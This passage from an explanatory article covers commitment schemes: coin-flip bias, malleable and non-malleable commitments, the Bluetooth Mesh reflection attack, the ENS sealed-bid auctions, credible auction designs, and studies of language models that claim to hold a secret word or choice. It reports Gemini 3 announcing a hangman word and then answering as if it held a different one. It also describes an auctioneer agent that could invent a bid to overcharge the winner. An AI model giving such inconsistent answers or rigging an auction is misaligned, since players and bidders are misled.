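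Quitting helps only in the secret round, when Alice has received the result and Bob has not. If a player quits earlier, the other player outputs a random bit that the quitter knows nothing about. After the secret round, the other player already has the result. Alice quits in the secret round with probability at most 1/r, and Bob's old bit differs from the result only half the time, so the bias is at most 1/(2r). If Alice wants Bob to output 1, she does about as well as possible by quitting the first time she sees a 0. In ten rounds, this gets her a 1 about 55 percent of the time. The final version adds a round and randomises which player receives the result first, which halves the bias.

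The table gives the bias in percentage points for protocols of equal length, not counting the preliminary computation. The last column covers only the simple strategy of quitting on the final coin, so the true bias is at least that large.

| Rounds | Cleve's lower bound | Moran and colleagues (at most) | Majority of coins (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.11 | 2.50 | 6.15 |
| 101 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
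| 1,001 | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.63 |

The preliminary computation needs more than commitments. It uses oblivious transfer, which lets a receiver obtain one of a sender's two messages without the sender learning which one. Moran and colleagues cite a proof by Cleve and Russell Impagliazzo that a protocol using commitment schemes without relying on how they work inside cannot reduce the bias below the order of 1/√r. Agents that have only commitments must therefore accept a larger bias or find someone to penalise the quitter.

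### When the player has not chosen yet

In all these protocols, Alice has chosen her number before she sends anything. A language model can announce that it has thought of a word without having settled on one. In November 2025, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 to host a game of hangman, as they reported in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026). A summary of the model's reasoning showed that it had picked GALAXY, and the model displayed six blanks. They then guessed the letter A. The next summary gave the word as JUNGLE, and the model replied that there was no A.

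Standard chat systems discard a model's hidden reasoning after each reply, so the next reply depends only on the visible conversation. Baldelli and colleagues prove that a model hosting a word-guessing game under this limitation cannot both keep more than one word possible and answer every question as if it had chosen one. Suppose the conversation so far fits both PLANET and PUZZLE, and the player asks whether the word contains an A. The right answer is yes for PLANET and no for PUZZLE. The host sees the same conversation either way and has the same probability of saying yes, so it cannot be reliably right for both words.

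They stopped each game after four turns and made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked whether it was one of five candidates that fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. Four open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) played 50 games each and passed between 2 and 12 percent of the time. When the system kept private notes, rewrote them after every turn and showed them to the model again, the same models passed 76 to 100 percent of the time. The notes worked less well in a second game, where the model played a patient with a secret illness and pass rates ranged from 18 to 96 percent, so some models need more than a place to store their choice.

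Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. In separate runs, they asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model picks one number and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying yes must add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models the sum was below 0.05, so they almost always answered no, whatever the number. But a sum near 1 doesn't prove that a model picked a number. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085 with ten numbers to choose from, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

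Their second test is harder to interpret. GPT-4o had to pick an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, and it contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average. It still contradicted itself in 72.5 percent of games when every prompt named the object and the instructions ranked all the objects by size, weight and other attributes. Many of the contradictions therefore came from bad comparisons rather than from forgetting the object. The models in both tests date from 2024 and 2025.

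Researchers disagree about whether a model asked to choose something secretly makes a choice that later changes or never makes one. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to secretly select one of ten items and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they used a copy of the conversation to ask the model which item it had selected. For every model with a reported figure, the item it named changed at least once in at least 94 percent of games. They interpret this as drift in the model's internal goal.

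Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the models may never have held a secret choice that could drift. He told two newer open-weight models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The transcript is then identical in every run, so the model is in the same state each time and cannot have chosen option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. Yet its later answers were spread across all ten options. When the prompt instead stated the secret choice, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 percent, and the drift almost disappeared. His argument doesn't rule out a favourite that is the same in every run, but a model with a settled favourite should have reported it consistently. His explanation therefore fits the evidence better, although he tested only two models. It also fits what Luo and colleagues found, that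 models stay consistent when the prompt contains their choice.

After the Hangman game, Gemini 3 admitted that it had not stored a secret word and offered to restart and print a hash of the new one. The hash would be a commitment, but once the model's hidden reasoning was gone, it could neither answer questions about the word nor open the commitment. The player could also find the word by hashing every word in a dictionary, since the offer did not mention a nonce.

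A working version needs a separate program that gets a word from the model, sends the player a commitment to it, and stores the word and nonce privately. The program includes the word in the model's prompt on every turn, which helps the model answer consistently. The commitment lets the player check afterwards that nobody replaced the word during the game. Private notes alone would not allow this check, because whoever runs the system could edit them.

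The program should also pick the word at random, because a commitment does not hide a choice that the other side can predict. GPT-OSS 120B, one of the Hangman models, revealed "planet" far more often than any other word, and the GPT-4o version that scored 1.085 said yes to 7 in about 60 percent of runs.

If the program had committed to GALAXY before the first guess, the model could still have answered that there was no A. But opening the commitment would have exposed the false answer, and the host could have avoided that only by refusing to open it.

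## Copying a sealed bid without reading it

A cheater can exploit another party's commitment without reading it. Suppose a city asks construction companies for sealed prices on a bridge and gives the contract to the lowest bidder. A rival intercepts one company's commitment and turns it into a commitment to a price one dollar lower, without learning either price. When the honest company opens its commitment, the rival uses that opening to work out how to open its own commitment, and wins the contract with the lower bid.

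A commitment scheme that lets a bidder copy a sealed bid without reading it is malleable. *Non-malleable cryptography* (Dolev, Dwork and Naor, 1991) defined the opposite property, non-malleability, and gave contract bidding as an application.

### Raising a bid of 5 to 6

Pedersen's scheme is malleable, as the toy group from the first section (arithmetic modulo 23, with g = 2 and h = 3) shows. In an auction where the highest bid wins, Alice bids 5 with nonce 4 and publishes the commitment 16. Bob multiplies 16 by 2 to get 32, which is 9 modulo 23, and submits 9. Since Alice's 16 is 2^5 · 3^4, Bob's 9 is 2^6 · 3^4, a commitment to 6 with Alice's nonce. He can't open it until Alice reveals 5 and 4, and then he reveals 6 and 4. The auctioneer computes 2^6 as 18 and 3^4 as 12, multiplies them to get 216, and reduces that to 9, which matches Bob's commitment.

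To win the bridge contract, Bob would divide the commitment, 16, by 2 instead. Dividing by 2 modulo 23 means multiplying by 12, because 2 · 12 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 8, which opens as a bid of 4. Bob can also scale bids. Squaring 16 gives 3 modulo 23, which opens as a bid of 10 with nonce 8.

Bob can also hide the copying. Multiplying by a power of 3 changes only the nonce, so he can turn 9 into 9 · 3^2 = 81, which is 12 modulo 23 and opens as 6 with nonce 6. If he picks the power at random, his commitment is equally likely to be any element of the group, so an auctioneer who compares it with Alice's cannot detect the copying.

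Hiding and binding both hold throughout. Bob learns nothing about Alice's bid until she opens her commitment to 16, and he never opens one commitment in two ways. The games that define these properties involve only one sender and one commitment, so they do not cover whether a second bidder can use the first bidder's string.

### Replaying the same string

A hash commitment has no algebra for Bob to exploit, but he can still replay it by submitting Alice's exact string as his own, waiting for her to open it, and repeating her opening. In an auction, a replay only ties with her bid, but in a negotiation it can be worth much more. Liskov, Lysyanskaya and colleagues, in *Mutually Independent Commitments*, describe a seller who commits to her lowest price and a buyer who copies the commitment as his highest bid. For the two agents that trade at the midpoint of their prices, honest commitments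 give a price of 50 if the seller would accept 40 and the buyer would pay 60. A buyer's agent that replays the seller's commitment pays 40 instead. If the seller's minimum turns out to be 70, the buyer's agent can refuse to open.

Dwork and Naor, in *Non-Malleability*, make the same point with a coin flip. Alice and Bob each encrypt a random bit and send it to a judge, who decrypts both and announces 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If Bob can copy Alice's bit, the result is always 0, and if he can reverse it, the result is always 1. He can do either without knowing her bit, so keeping it secret does not make his bit independent of hers.

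The forecasting contest Foresight Arena may be open to replay, because the hashes Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe do not include the agent's address. Unless the contract rejects duplicates, an agent could submit a copy of a successful rival's hash, wait for the reveal and receive the same score.

### Comparing the rival with one who sees nothing

Bob's bid can be related to Alice's by luck, so the definition of non-malleability compares him with a simulator, an imaginary bidder that knows how likely each of Alice's possible bids is but never sees her commitment. A scheme is non-malleable if, for any relation between two bids that a computer can check efficiently, Bob produces a bid with that relation to Alice's at most negligibly more often than some simulator does.

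Suppose Alice's bid is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the relation is "exactly one more than Alice's". A simulator can only guess, so it succeeds with probability at most 1 in 1,000. With Pedersen commitments, Bob succeeds every time. The definition doesn't count a refusal to open as a success. No commitment scheme can stop Bob from refusing whenever Alice's bid is, say, above 500, because he sees her bid before he has to open his own.

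Dolev and colleagues' definition also makes an exception for copying a message exactly. In their setting, Alice commits to Bob while Bob commits to Charlie, and Alice and Charlie don't know about each other. If Bob forwards every message in both directions, Charlie receives exactly what an honest sender with Alice's value would have sent, so no scheme can help him tell the difference. Ferreira and Weinberg make the same exception in their auction model.

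In an auction, the auctioneer usually receives all the commitments and can reject duplicates. But this doesn't catch Bob's disguised copies of Pedersen commitments. Also, if Bob has a faster connection, a plain copy arrives first and the auctioneer rejects Alice's original.

### Putting the bidder inside the hash

A better remedy for hash commitments is to include the bidder's identity and the auction number:

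c = H(bidder, auction number, bid, nonce)

When Bob opens a commitment, the auctioneer recomputes the hash using Bob's identity. If he copied Alice's commitment, the check fails because her hash was computed with her identity. In the random oracle model, a modified copy fails too. If Bob submits a hash he computed himself, he chose the bid without any help from hers. If he submits any other string, he has to find an opening for it later. With q attempts at a λ-bit hash, his chance of finding one is about q/2^λ, which is negligible for a 256-bit hash.

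The auction number prevents a different replay. Without it, someone could take Alice's signed commitment from one auction and submit it in her name in another. Once she opened it in the first auction, the attacker could open it in the second.

Real hash functions can fall short of that model. SHA-256, for example, allows length extension, which means that anyone who knows the hash and length of a text can compute the hash of that text with certain extra bytes added at the end, without knowing the text. If an auctioneer accepts nonces of any length and leaves out identities, Bob can turn Alice's commitment into a different commitment to the same bid with a longer nonce. Fixed-length fields prevent this, and SHA-3 does not allow length extension.

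Adding the bidder's identity to the message in a plain Pedersen commitment does not prevent copying. Suppose the message is 1,000 times the bidder's number plus the bid, so bidder 1 offers 500 by committing to 1,500. Bidder 2 can multiply that commitment by g^1001 to get a commitment to 2,501, which is an offer of 501 under his own number.

### Signatures, proofs and the order of opening

A signature on the outside of a commitment identifies the sender but does not prevent malleation, because Bob can sign his 9 just as Alice can sign her 16. Ferreira and Weinberg suggest making Pedersen's scheme non-malleable by first signing the bid with a non-malleable signature scheme. Alice then commits to the bid and signature together, so Bob would need to replace her signature with his own on a bid he doesn't know. This assumes the auctioneer knows which public key belongs to which bidder.

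The auctioneer could also demand proof that each bidder knows the opening of its commitment, and Bob doesn't know the opening of his. But Dwork and Naor warn that the proof may itself be malleable. The standard proof for a Pedersen commitment c = g^m · h^r is an example. Alice picks random numbers a and b and sends t = g^a · h^b. The auctioneer replies with a random challenge e, and she answers with u = a + e·m and v = b + e·r, both modulo q. The auctioneer accepts if g^u · h^v equals t · c^e. Alice's answers reveal nothing about m, because a and b mask it.

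Suppose the auctioneer sends every bidder the same challenge, e. Bob sends Alice's t as his own, waits for her answers, adds e to u and leaves v alone. This multiplies both sides of the check by g^e, so Bob's proof for c · g passes even though he doesn't know the opening. In the toy group, let a = 3, b = 2 and e = 2. Alice sends t = 3, u = 2 and v = 10. Bob sends 3, 4 and 10, and both sides of his check come to 13. To stop him, each bidder can compute its own challenge by hashing its identity, the auction number, c and t. Bob's challenge then differs from Alice's, so he can't adapt her answers. Like the hash commitment, this version relies on the random oracle model.

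With only two parties, the order of opening can also prevent copying. In a protocol by Liskov and colleagues, Alice commits before Bob, then Bob opens before Alice. If Bob derived his commitment from hers, he cannot open it, because he has not seen her opening. Alice can't have copied Bob's commitment, because she committed first. The protocol uses a perfectly binding scheme and needs neither identities nor trusted parameters. But Alice sees Bob's price before she decides whether to open her own, so she can still abort selectively.

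### From logarithmic rounds to one message

The remedies above rely on an idealised hash function, known identities or a fixed order of opening. The scheme of Dolev and colleagues needs no trusted centre, and its users don't need to know who the other users are or how many there are. But they must exchange messages over a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the security parameter λ, and Liskov and colleagues judged the scheme "quite impractical".

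In 2002 Boaz Barak reduced the number of rounds to a constant, as Dwork and Naor recount. Researchers already had non-malleable schemes for parties who share a trusted random string, so Barak designed a coin-flipping protocol to produce such a string. A cheater in the middle takes part in two flips, one with Alice and one with Charlie. The protocol succeeds if he can only make the two strings identical or leave them independent. *Textbook Non-Malleable Commitments* reduced the number of rounds to three. Later two-round schemes rest on stronger assumptions, typically that a problem stays hard even for attackers with much more computing time than the usual definitions allow.

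One message is enough if everyone trusts some public parameters in advance. In a common design that Dwork and Naor describe, Alice picks a one-time key and commits to it. She then commits to her bid, using parameters that depend on her commitment to the key, and uses the key to compute a tag, a kind of checksum, on the commitment to the bid. If Bob keeps her commitment to the key, he cannot compute the tag for an altered bid. If he replaces it, the parameters change and her commitment to the bid no longer fits them.

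Many of these efficient schemes give a weaker guarantee. Bob may commit to a related bid, but he cannot open it. That is enough for an auction that ignores unopened bids, unless somebody else can open them, as the judge can in Dwork and Naor's coin flip. The related bid then counts without Bob's help.

### Bluetooth devices that accepted their own commitments

A well-documented copying attack targets the commit-reveal protocol that Bluetooth Mesh uses to add new devices to a network, such as a set of connected lights. The user transfers a secret code between the new device and the provisioner, the device that admits new members. Each side commits to the code with its own nonce. They exchange commitments, then nonces, and each checks that the other knew the code.

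*BlueMirror* (Claverie and Lopes Esteves, 2021) showed that an attacker can send the provisioner's own commitment and nonce back to it. The check succeeds because both sides are supposed to commit to the same code, and the formula doesn't include the sender's identity. According to *CVE-2020-26560 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the attacker can finish authentication without the code and may obtain the network's keys. The Bluetooth SIG, the industry group that maintains the standard, recommends in *Bluetooth Security* that provisioners reject commitments and nonces identical to their own.

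A similar attack works on a pairing method in which the user types a 20-bit passkey. The devices commit to one bit of it in each of 20 rounds. The attacker reflects the first device's public key and all its commitments, and learns one bit from each opening by trying both possible values. The attacker then uses the whole passkey to impersonate the first device to the second. Claverie and Lopes Esteves found seven attacks in total and confirmed their results on real implementations.

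Bluetooth researchers also use "malleable commitment" for a different flaw. In *Tamarin-based Analysis of Bluetooth Uncovers Two Practical Pairing Confusion Attacks*, Claverie, Avoine and colleagues describe an attacker that sends an arbitrary string as its commitment, works out the code from the honest device's opening, and then calculates a nonce that makes the string valid. This is a failure of binding, because the attacker chooses the message after committing. Rejecting duplicates doesn't help, because the attacker copies nothing. *BlueMirror* concluded that this flaw required a change to the mesh specification.

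### Agents that bid in many auctions at once

For most software agents, a salted hash (a hash with a nonce) that includes the bidder's identity and the auction number is enough. The auctioneer must check the identity, for instance by requiring a signature, and must close the commit phase before anyone opens a bid. The agent must also use a new nonce for every auction. If it reuses one, opening its first bid reveals the nonce for the second, and rivals can then find the second bid by guessing. With these precautions, rivals can't use an agent's sealed bids to construct related ones, even if it has a thousand outstanding. The precautions don't stop a seller from inventing bidders under new identities.

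An agent needs a more elaborate scheme when it must prove a fact about a sealed bid, such as that the bid is within its budget. Pedersen commitments suit such proofs because anyone can do arithmetic on them, but this also makes them malleable. An agent that uses them should therefore attach a proof that it knows the opening, with its identity and the auction number hashed into the challenge.

No commitment scheme protects a bid after it is opened. An agent might bid 500 for a server contract in an auction that opens its bids at noon, and bid 500 for an identical contract in another auction that accepts bids until one o'clock. Its rivals in the later auction can then read the first bid and offer 501.

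## Sealed-bid auctions: unrevealed bids and invented bidders

Including a bidder's identity in the hash stops rivals from copying a sealed bid, but it doesn't make the bidder open the bid. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) addressed that problem by requiring a deposit. ENS registers names such as example.eth, which people can use in place of long addresses on the Ethereum blockchain. From May 2017 to May 2019, it allocated names through sealed-bid auctions, and a bidder who left a bid unopened lost the ether (Ethereum's currency) deposited with it.

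### How the ENS auctions worked

In *ENSIP-2* (2016), nick.eth, avsa.eth and maurelian set out the rules, which a smart contract carried out. Anyone could start an auction by submitting the hash of a name. For the next 72 hours, bidders sent the contract sealed bids, each with a deposit large enough to cover it. A sealed bid was a hash of four items:

H(hash of the name, bidder's address, bid, nonce)

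Bidders then had 48 hours to open their bids. The highest opened bid won, but the winner paid only the second-highest bid, or 0.01 ether if there was no other. The contract held this payment as a deposit and refunded it to any owner who gave up the name after a year or more. ENS still runs a search page for unclaimed deposits.

Economists call a second-price, or Vickrey, auction truthful because this price rule makes it safe to bid what the name is worth to you. Suppose a name is worth 10 to Alice and her strongest rival bids 5. Alice pays 5 whether she bids 6, 10 or 20. If she bid less than 10, she would risk losing the name when she could have bought it for less than it is worth to her. Bidding more than 10 would change the result only if her strongest rival also bid more than 10 and she outbid them, and she would then pay more than the name is worth to her.

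A losing bidder who opened the bid in time got back 99.5 percent of the deposit, while one who opened it late got back 0.5 percent. If a bid stayed sealed for more than two weeks and five days, anyone could cancel it and collect 0.5 percent of the deposit, and the contract "burned" (destroyed) the rest.

The penalty for lateness was meant to prevent blackmail. Suppose Alice has won with a bid of 10 ether, the next-highest opened bid is 2, and Bob still holds a sealed bid of 9. If late openings counted, he could threaten to raise her price from 2 to 9 unless she paid him. He can make the same threat before the deadline, but if he then stays silent, he loses about 8.9 ether of his deposit that he could have recovered by opening his bid. His silence saves Alice only 7 ether, so she will not pay him enough to cover that loss.

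Enforcing the ENS contract did not require Bob's identity, unlike going to court in Blum's coin flip, because the contract already held his money. His deposit is a strategic commitment in Schelling's sense because it makes opening the bid his best option and is visible to everyone.

### What the deposits gave away

The hash hid the bid, but the deposit was public and a bid could not exceed it. A rival who saw Alice deposit 3 ether for a name knew that 3.01 would beat her. If she deposited 0.01, the lowest amount allowed, her bid had to be exactly 0.01. Alice could hide a bid of 3 by depositing 10, but this tied up another 7 ether for days, and she would lose all 10 if she forgot to open the bid.

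A sealed bid did not show which name it was for, which gave bidders some protection. However, the contract also let bidders start an auction and bid in one transaction, which linked the bid to the name. Bidders could obscure the link by starting dummy auctions for other names at the same time.

The names themselves were hashed without a nonce, so anyone could hash a dictionary and see which words were for sale. ENS depended on such guessing to enforce its ban on names of six characters or fewer. The contract received only hashes and could not measure a name's length, so it paid a reward to anyone who reported a name that was too short.

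*A Sealed-bid Auction with Fund Binding* (2022) proposes to hide deposits among ordinary payments. Each bidder sends the money to a new one-time address, which looks like any other until the bid is opened. In one three-day period, 4,458 Ethereum addresses holding between 0.1 and 0.5 ether fitted the pattern, so an observer would have had trouble picking out the bids. Only 1,286 addresses held between 0.5 and 1 ether, so larger bids would have been easier to spot.

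### Why ENS dropped the auctions

*Ethereum Name Service*, a 2021 measurement study, counted 338,252 valid bids from 17,625 addresses for the 274,052 names that the auctions registered. That is about 1.2 bids per name, so at least three in four names had a single valid bid. The price was the minimum of 0.01 ether for 92.8 percent of names. The highest bidder offered 201,709 ether for ethfinex.eth but paid only that minimum because of the second-price rule. The buyer of darkmarket.eth paid over 20,000 ether, worth about $5 million at the time.

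For most buyers, then, the auction was a slow way to pay a fixed price. Slides by an ENS developer (Inoue, 2019, *ENS*) list three transactions (open, reveal and finalise) and a duration of five days. In the first six weeks, the auctions burned more than $2.7 million worth of ether in penalties, according to Vice's *Why Did This Company Burn $2.6M Worth of Ether?* The 0.5 percent fee on losing bids would account for all of that only if losers had revealed bids worth $540 million, so unrevealed bids probably account for part of it.

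The specification had always provided for a replacement after about two years, and instant registration took over on 4 May 2019, according to Unlock Protocol's *Ethereum Name Service (ENS)*. The new system kept a small commit-reveal step. Lead developer Nick Johnson explained in The Block's *Ethereum Name Service gets upgrade; turning existing domains into non-fungible tokens* (2019) that a buyer first commits to registering a name and then registers it at least a minute later. This prevents front-running, in which an onlooker sees a request for a name and registers it first.

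### A seller who invents a bid

ENS had no reason to inflate prices because it did not keep the money, but an ordinary seller keeps it and so has a reason to. Suppose two bidders value an item at 5 and 10. In an honest second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays 5. Ferreira and Weinberg point out that a seller who has read both bids can instead claim that a third bidder offered 9, and charge the winner 9. The winner cannot tell this price from one set by a real rival, and the loser learns only that it lost.

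Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li (2020) call an auction credible if the seller cannot raise its expected revenue by breaking the rules in a way that no bidder could detect. They proved a trilemma for sales of a single item. A revenue-maximizing auction can have any two of the following properties, but not all three: being truthful, being credible, and finishing within a fixed number of rounds. Only one auction format achieves each pair, and all three formats use a reserve price, a minimum below which the seller keeps the item.

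| Auction | Truthful | Credible | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | No | One |
| First-price | No | Yes | One |
| Ascending price | Yes | Yes | No fixed limit |

In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so an invented bid cannot raise the price. But bidders who offer the full amount the item is worth to them gain nothing by winning, so they have to guess how much less to bid. In an ascending auction, the seller raises the price in small steps until one bidder remains. The seller can invent a rival to push the price up, but risks losing the sale because the last real bidder could quit at any step. The weakness of this format is that it can take many steps to finish.

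Online advertising shows why sellers care about this choice. Ad auctions must finish in milliseconds, which rules out a long ascending auction. Ferreira and Weinberg report that major exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions because advertisers wanted transparency. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2023) cites the US Justice Department's 2023 lawsuit against Google, which alleges that the company manipulated ad auctions in ways that let it overcharge advertisers.

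### The Deferred Revelation Auction

Ferreira and Weinberg get around the trilemma by assuming that the seller cannot break a commitment scheme. Their Deferred Revelation Auction is a second-price auction with two rounds:

1. Each bidder sends the seller a commitment to its bid, backed by a deposit. The seller forwards all the commitments to every bidder.
2. Each bidder opens its commitment, and the seller forwards the openings.

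The highest opened bid wins if it meets the reserve, and the winner pays the second-highest opened bid or the reserve, whichever is higher. Every bidder that fails to open its bid pays a fine to the winner.

Without the fine, sealing the bids would not stop the fraud, because the seller could still choose which bids to open, like the forecaster who seals every possible set of answers. Suppose there is one real buyer, whose value is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. An honest seller does best with a reserve of 5 (or 6), which earns an average of 3. A dishonest seller can also seal false bids of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. If the buyer opens a bid of 8, the seller opens 6, 7 and 8 and leaves the other two sealed. Ties go to the real buyer, who pays 8.

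Now suppose the seller must pay the winner 5 for each bid it leaves sealed. Against a buyer who bids 8, it would collect 8 but pay 10 for leaving two bids sealed. It does better to open every bid, so that its own false bid of 10 wins and it keeps the item. The table shows what the seller earns in each case.

| Buyer's value | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
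| Honest seller | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Five false bids, no fine | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Five false bids, fine of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 1.4 |

A seller who cheats more cautiously, with a single false bid of 8, earns 2.4 on average, still less than an honest seller. But if the fine is only 4, a single false bid of 6 earns the seller 3.1 on average, because the seller collects 6 when the buyer has any of the five highest values and still nets 1 when the buyer's value is 5.

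The fine must not go to the seller, who would then be paying itself. Nor can the auction simply stop when a bid stays sealed, because any bidder could then block the sale by disappearing. Restarting it would let the seller use the bids it had already seen. (A committee able to decrypt every bid would remove the choice altogether, at the cost of having to trust the committee.)

### When no fine is large enough

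The size of the fine depends on how likely very high values are. Ferreira and Weinberg's main result covers distributions with a monotone hazard rate, meaning that among buyers willing to pay at least x, the share who would refuse to pay slightly more never falls as x rises. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions qualify. For any such distribution, a fine equal to the reserve price makes honesty the seller's best strategy, however many bidders there are.

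The auction fails badly if high values are much more common. Suppose the chance that a buyer will pay at least x is 1/x, for every x from 1 upwards. Any fixed price then earns 1 on average, since doubling the price halves the chance of a sale. Let the fine be 100, and let the seller seal false bids of 900, 8,100 and 72,900. If the buyer bids below 900, the seller opens all three. Otherwise, the seller opens only those that do not exceed the buyer's bid.

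| Buyer's value | Probability | Price minus fines | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 900 | 99.889% | 0 | 0 |
| 900 to 8,100 | 0.099% | 700 | 0.69 |
| 8,100 to 72,900 | 0.011% | 8,000 | 0.88 |
| 72,900 or more | 0.0014% | 72,900 | 1.00 |

The seller earns 2.57 on average instead of 1. A fine of 1,000 would not help, because the seller could earn the same average with false bids ten times as high. With more false bids, spaced further apart, the seller's average can exceed any limit.

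This seller makes a sale in only one auction out of 900, so the example matters more as a limit on what can be proved than as a likely fraud. It also requires that buyers' values have no upper bound. If there is a highest possible value, a fine above it always works, because leaving a false bid sealed would cost the seller more than any buyer could pay. But every honest bidder must then deposit that much too.

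Some distributions fall between these cases. Their chance of a sale at price x falls as 1/x^k, with k greater than 1, and they are called α-strongly regular, where α is 1 − 1/k. When several bidders compete, no fine makes the original auction fully credible for every such distribution, but a large enough one can limit the seller's gain from cheating. With ten bidders and k = 2, Ferreira and Weinberg's formula shows that a fine of 160,000 times the reserve guarantees an honest seller at least 99 percent of what cheating could earn. A smaller fine may be enough, but their proof doesn't establish that.

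### Public bids, rising deposits and several items

Part of the difficulty is that bidders in the original auction communicate only with the seller. The seller can tell Alice that bidding has closed, get her to open her bid, and then send Bob a commitment from an invented bidder, Charlie, with a bid based on hers. Bob believes that bidding is still open, and neither he nor Alice can see what the other received. The commitment scheme can't prevent this, because the seller learned Alice's bid when she opened it as the scheme intends.

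Chitra and colleagues have everyone publish commitments and openings on a channel that all the bidders can read, such as a blockchain. The seller can still invent bidders, but it must commit to their bids before any real bid is open. This is enough to make the auction fully credible for every α above 0. They prove that the following deposit suffices for n bidders, a reserve price r and α between 0 and 1:

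r · (n/α)^((1 − α)/α) · (1/(1 − α))^(1/α)

For ten bidders and α = 1/2 (the case k = 2), it comes to r · 20 · 4, or 80 times the reserve. That is far less than 160,000 times, but still a lot to ask of someone who may bid only slightly above the reserve. Even with public messages, the auction fails at α = 0 for a distribution that Chitra and colleagues found. The results also assume that nobody can keep a rival's bid off the channel. Researchers are still working on how to prevent this, as in *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026).

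*Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg, 2022) handles the α = 0 case by increasing the deposit as the auction proceeds. All bidders first seal their bids. In each round, the seller asks the remaining bidders whether their bids reach a new threshold equal to the current deposit. Those who say no drop out, and the rest add to their deposits. When at most one bidder says yes, all bidders open their bids, including those who dropped out. Anyone who refuses to open their bid, or who lied about a threshold, forfeits their deposit to the winner.

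Suppose the deposit is 200 and the last real buyer drops out because its value is below 200. The seller could still sell to that buyer by leaving a false bid sealed, but it would lose the deposit and collect less than 200 from the sale. The auction is therefore credible for every distribution with a finite best price. If the thresholds double each round, they rise from 1 to above 1,000 in ten steps, while an ascending auction with steps of 1 needs about a thousand. The seller can keep the average number of rounds constant by adapting the thresholds to the distribution, but the number of rounds has no limit in the worst case.

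Sellers with more than one item have another way to cheat. Ganesh and Zhang (2025), in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, give the example of a seller who has k identical items, announces k + 1, and ensures that an invented bidder wins the extra one. They show that the Deferred Revelation Auction still works on a public ledger if the possible sets of winners form a matroid. In a matroid, every subset of an allowed set is also allowed, and a smaller allowed set can always add some new member from a larger one and remain allowed.

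Selling k identical items, one to each winner, meets this condition, and so do separate quotas for different regions. The condition fails if Alice wants two neighbouring market stalls together while Bob and Charlie each want one of them. Alice can win alone, or Bob and Charlie can win together, but neither man can win alongside Alice. Ganesh and Zhang prove that the auction is not credible for any rule that is not a matroid.

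When bidders' values have a monotone hazard rate, a deposit equal to the largest reserve price among the bidders is enough, as it is for one item, and no smaller deposit is enough in general. The auction burns forfeited deposits rather than paying them to the winner. With several winners and private messages, a seller who could not prove the burning would have to convince each winner separately by paying each one the full amount. The deposit also reveals less than in the ENS auctions because its size does not depend on the bid.

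### A sealed-bid format for language-model agents

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) propose a message format for auctions between AI agents. It builds on two widely used protocols. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find one another and delegate tasks, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Neither protocol specifies how an auction should work.

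In the proposed format, a bidder sends the auctioneer its bid and a hash of it, and later sends the bid again with the nonce. The auctioneer then announces the winner and the payments. A program between the agents checks every message. It blocks any bid from reaching another bidder before bidding closes, checks that the hash matches the bid and nonce sent later, and requires the winner to pay the second-highest bid when there is one item.

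The first message contains the bid, so the hash hides nothing from the auctioneer. Albayaydh and Zhao include the hash to prevent a bidder from lowering its offer later, but a signature on the bid would do that just as well. An auctioneer that has read bids of 65 and 90 can submit a bid of 89 from an invented bidder before the close. Every check would pass, and the winner would pay 89 instead of 65. The format has no deposit and no penalty for refusing to open.

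The experiment ran 30 trials with each of two open-weight models from Meta. In each trial, three agents bid for one item, and the agent with the highest value, set at 90, won every time. That agent bid 90 in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout, but only once with Llama 3.1 8B, where its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. The experiment did not include a dishonest auctioneer.

The results do not contradict the auction's guarantee that a bidder cannot do better than bid its value, although Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the guarantee depends on the model. If the second-highest bid was 65, an agent that bid 75 or 100 won at the same price as one that bid its value of 90. The smaller model's bidding would cost it money only against closer rivals. For example, a bid of 75 loses to a rival's bid of 80, and a bid of 100 can win at a price of 95. The trials apparently never varied the winner's value,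 so they do not show how often this would happen.

All the auction trials used the checking program, so they do not show whether it made a difference. In a separate bargaining task, where two agents divided two goods, the program made the results more consistent. The standard deviation of efficiency (the share of the best possible joint value that the agents achieved) fell from 0.152 to 0.083 for the smaller model and from 0.066 to 0.058 for the larger one.

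To protect bidders from the auctioneer, the format would have to leave the bid out of the first message and send every bidder's commitment to all the others. It would also have to require a deposit from each bidder before accepting its commitment. Otherwise, the auctioneer could commit to any number of false bids and open only the most profitable ones.

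## Atomic swaps: exchanging two assets without a trusted party

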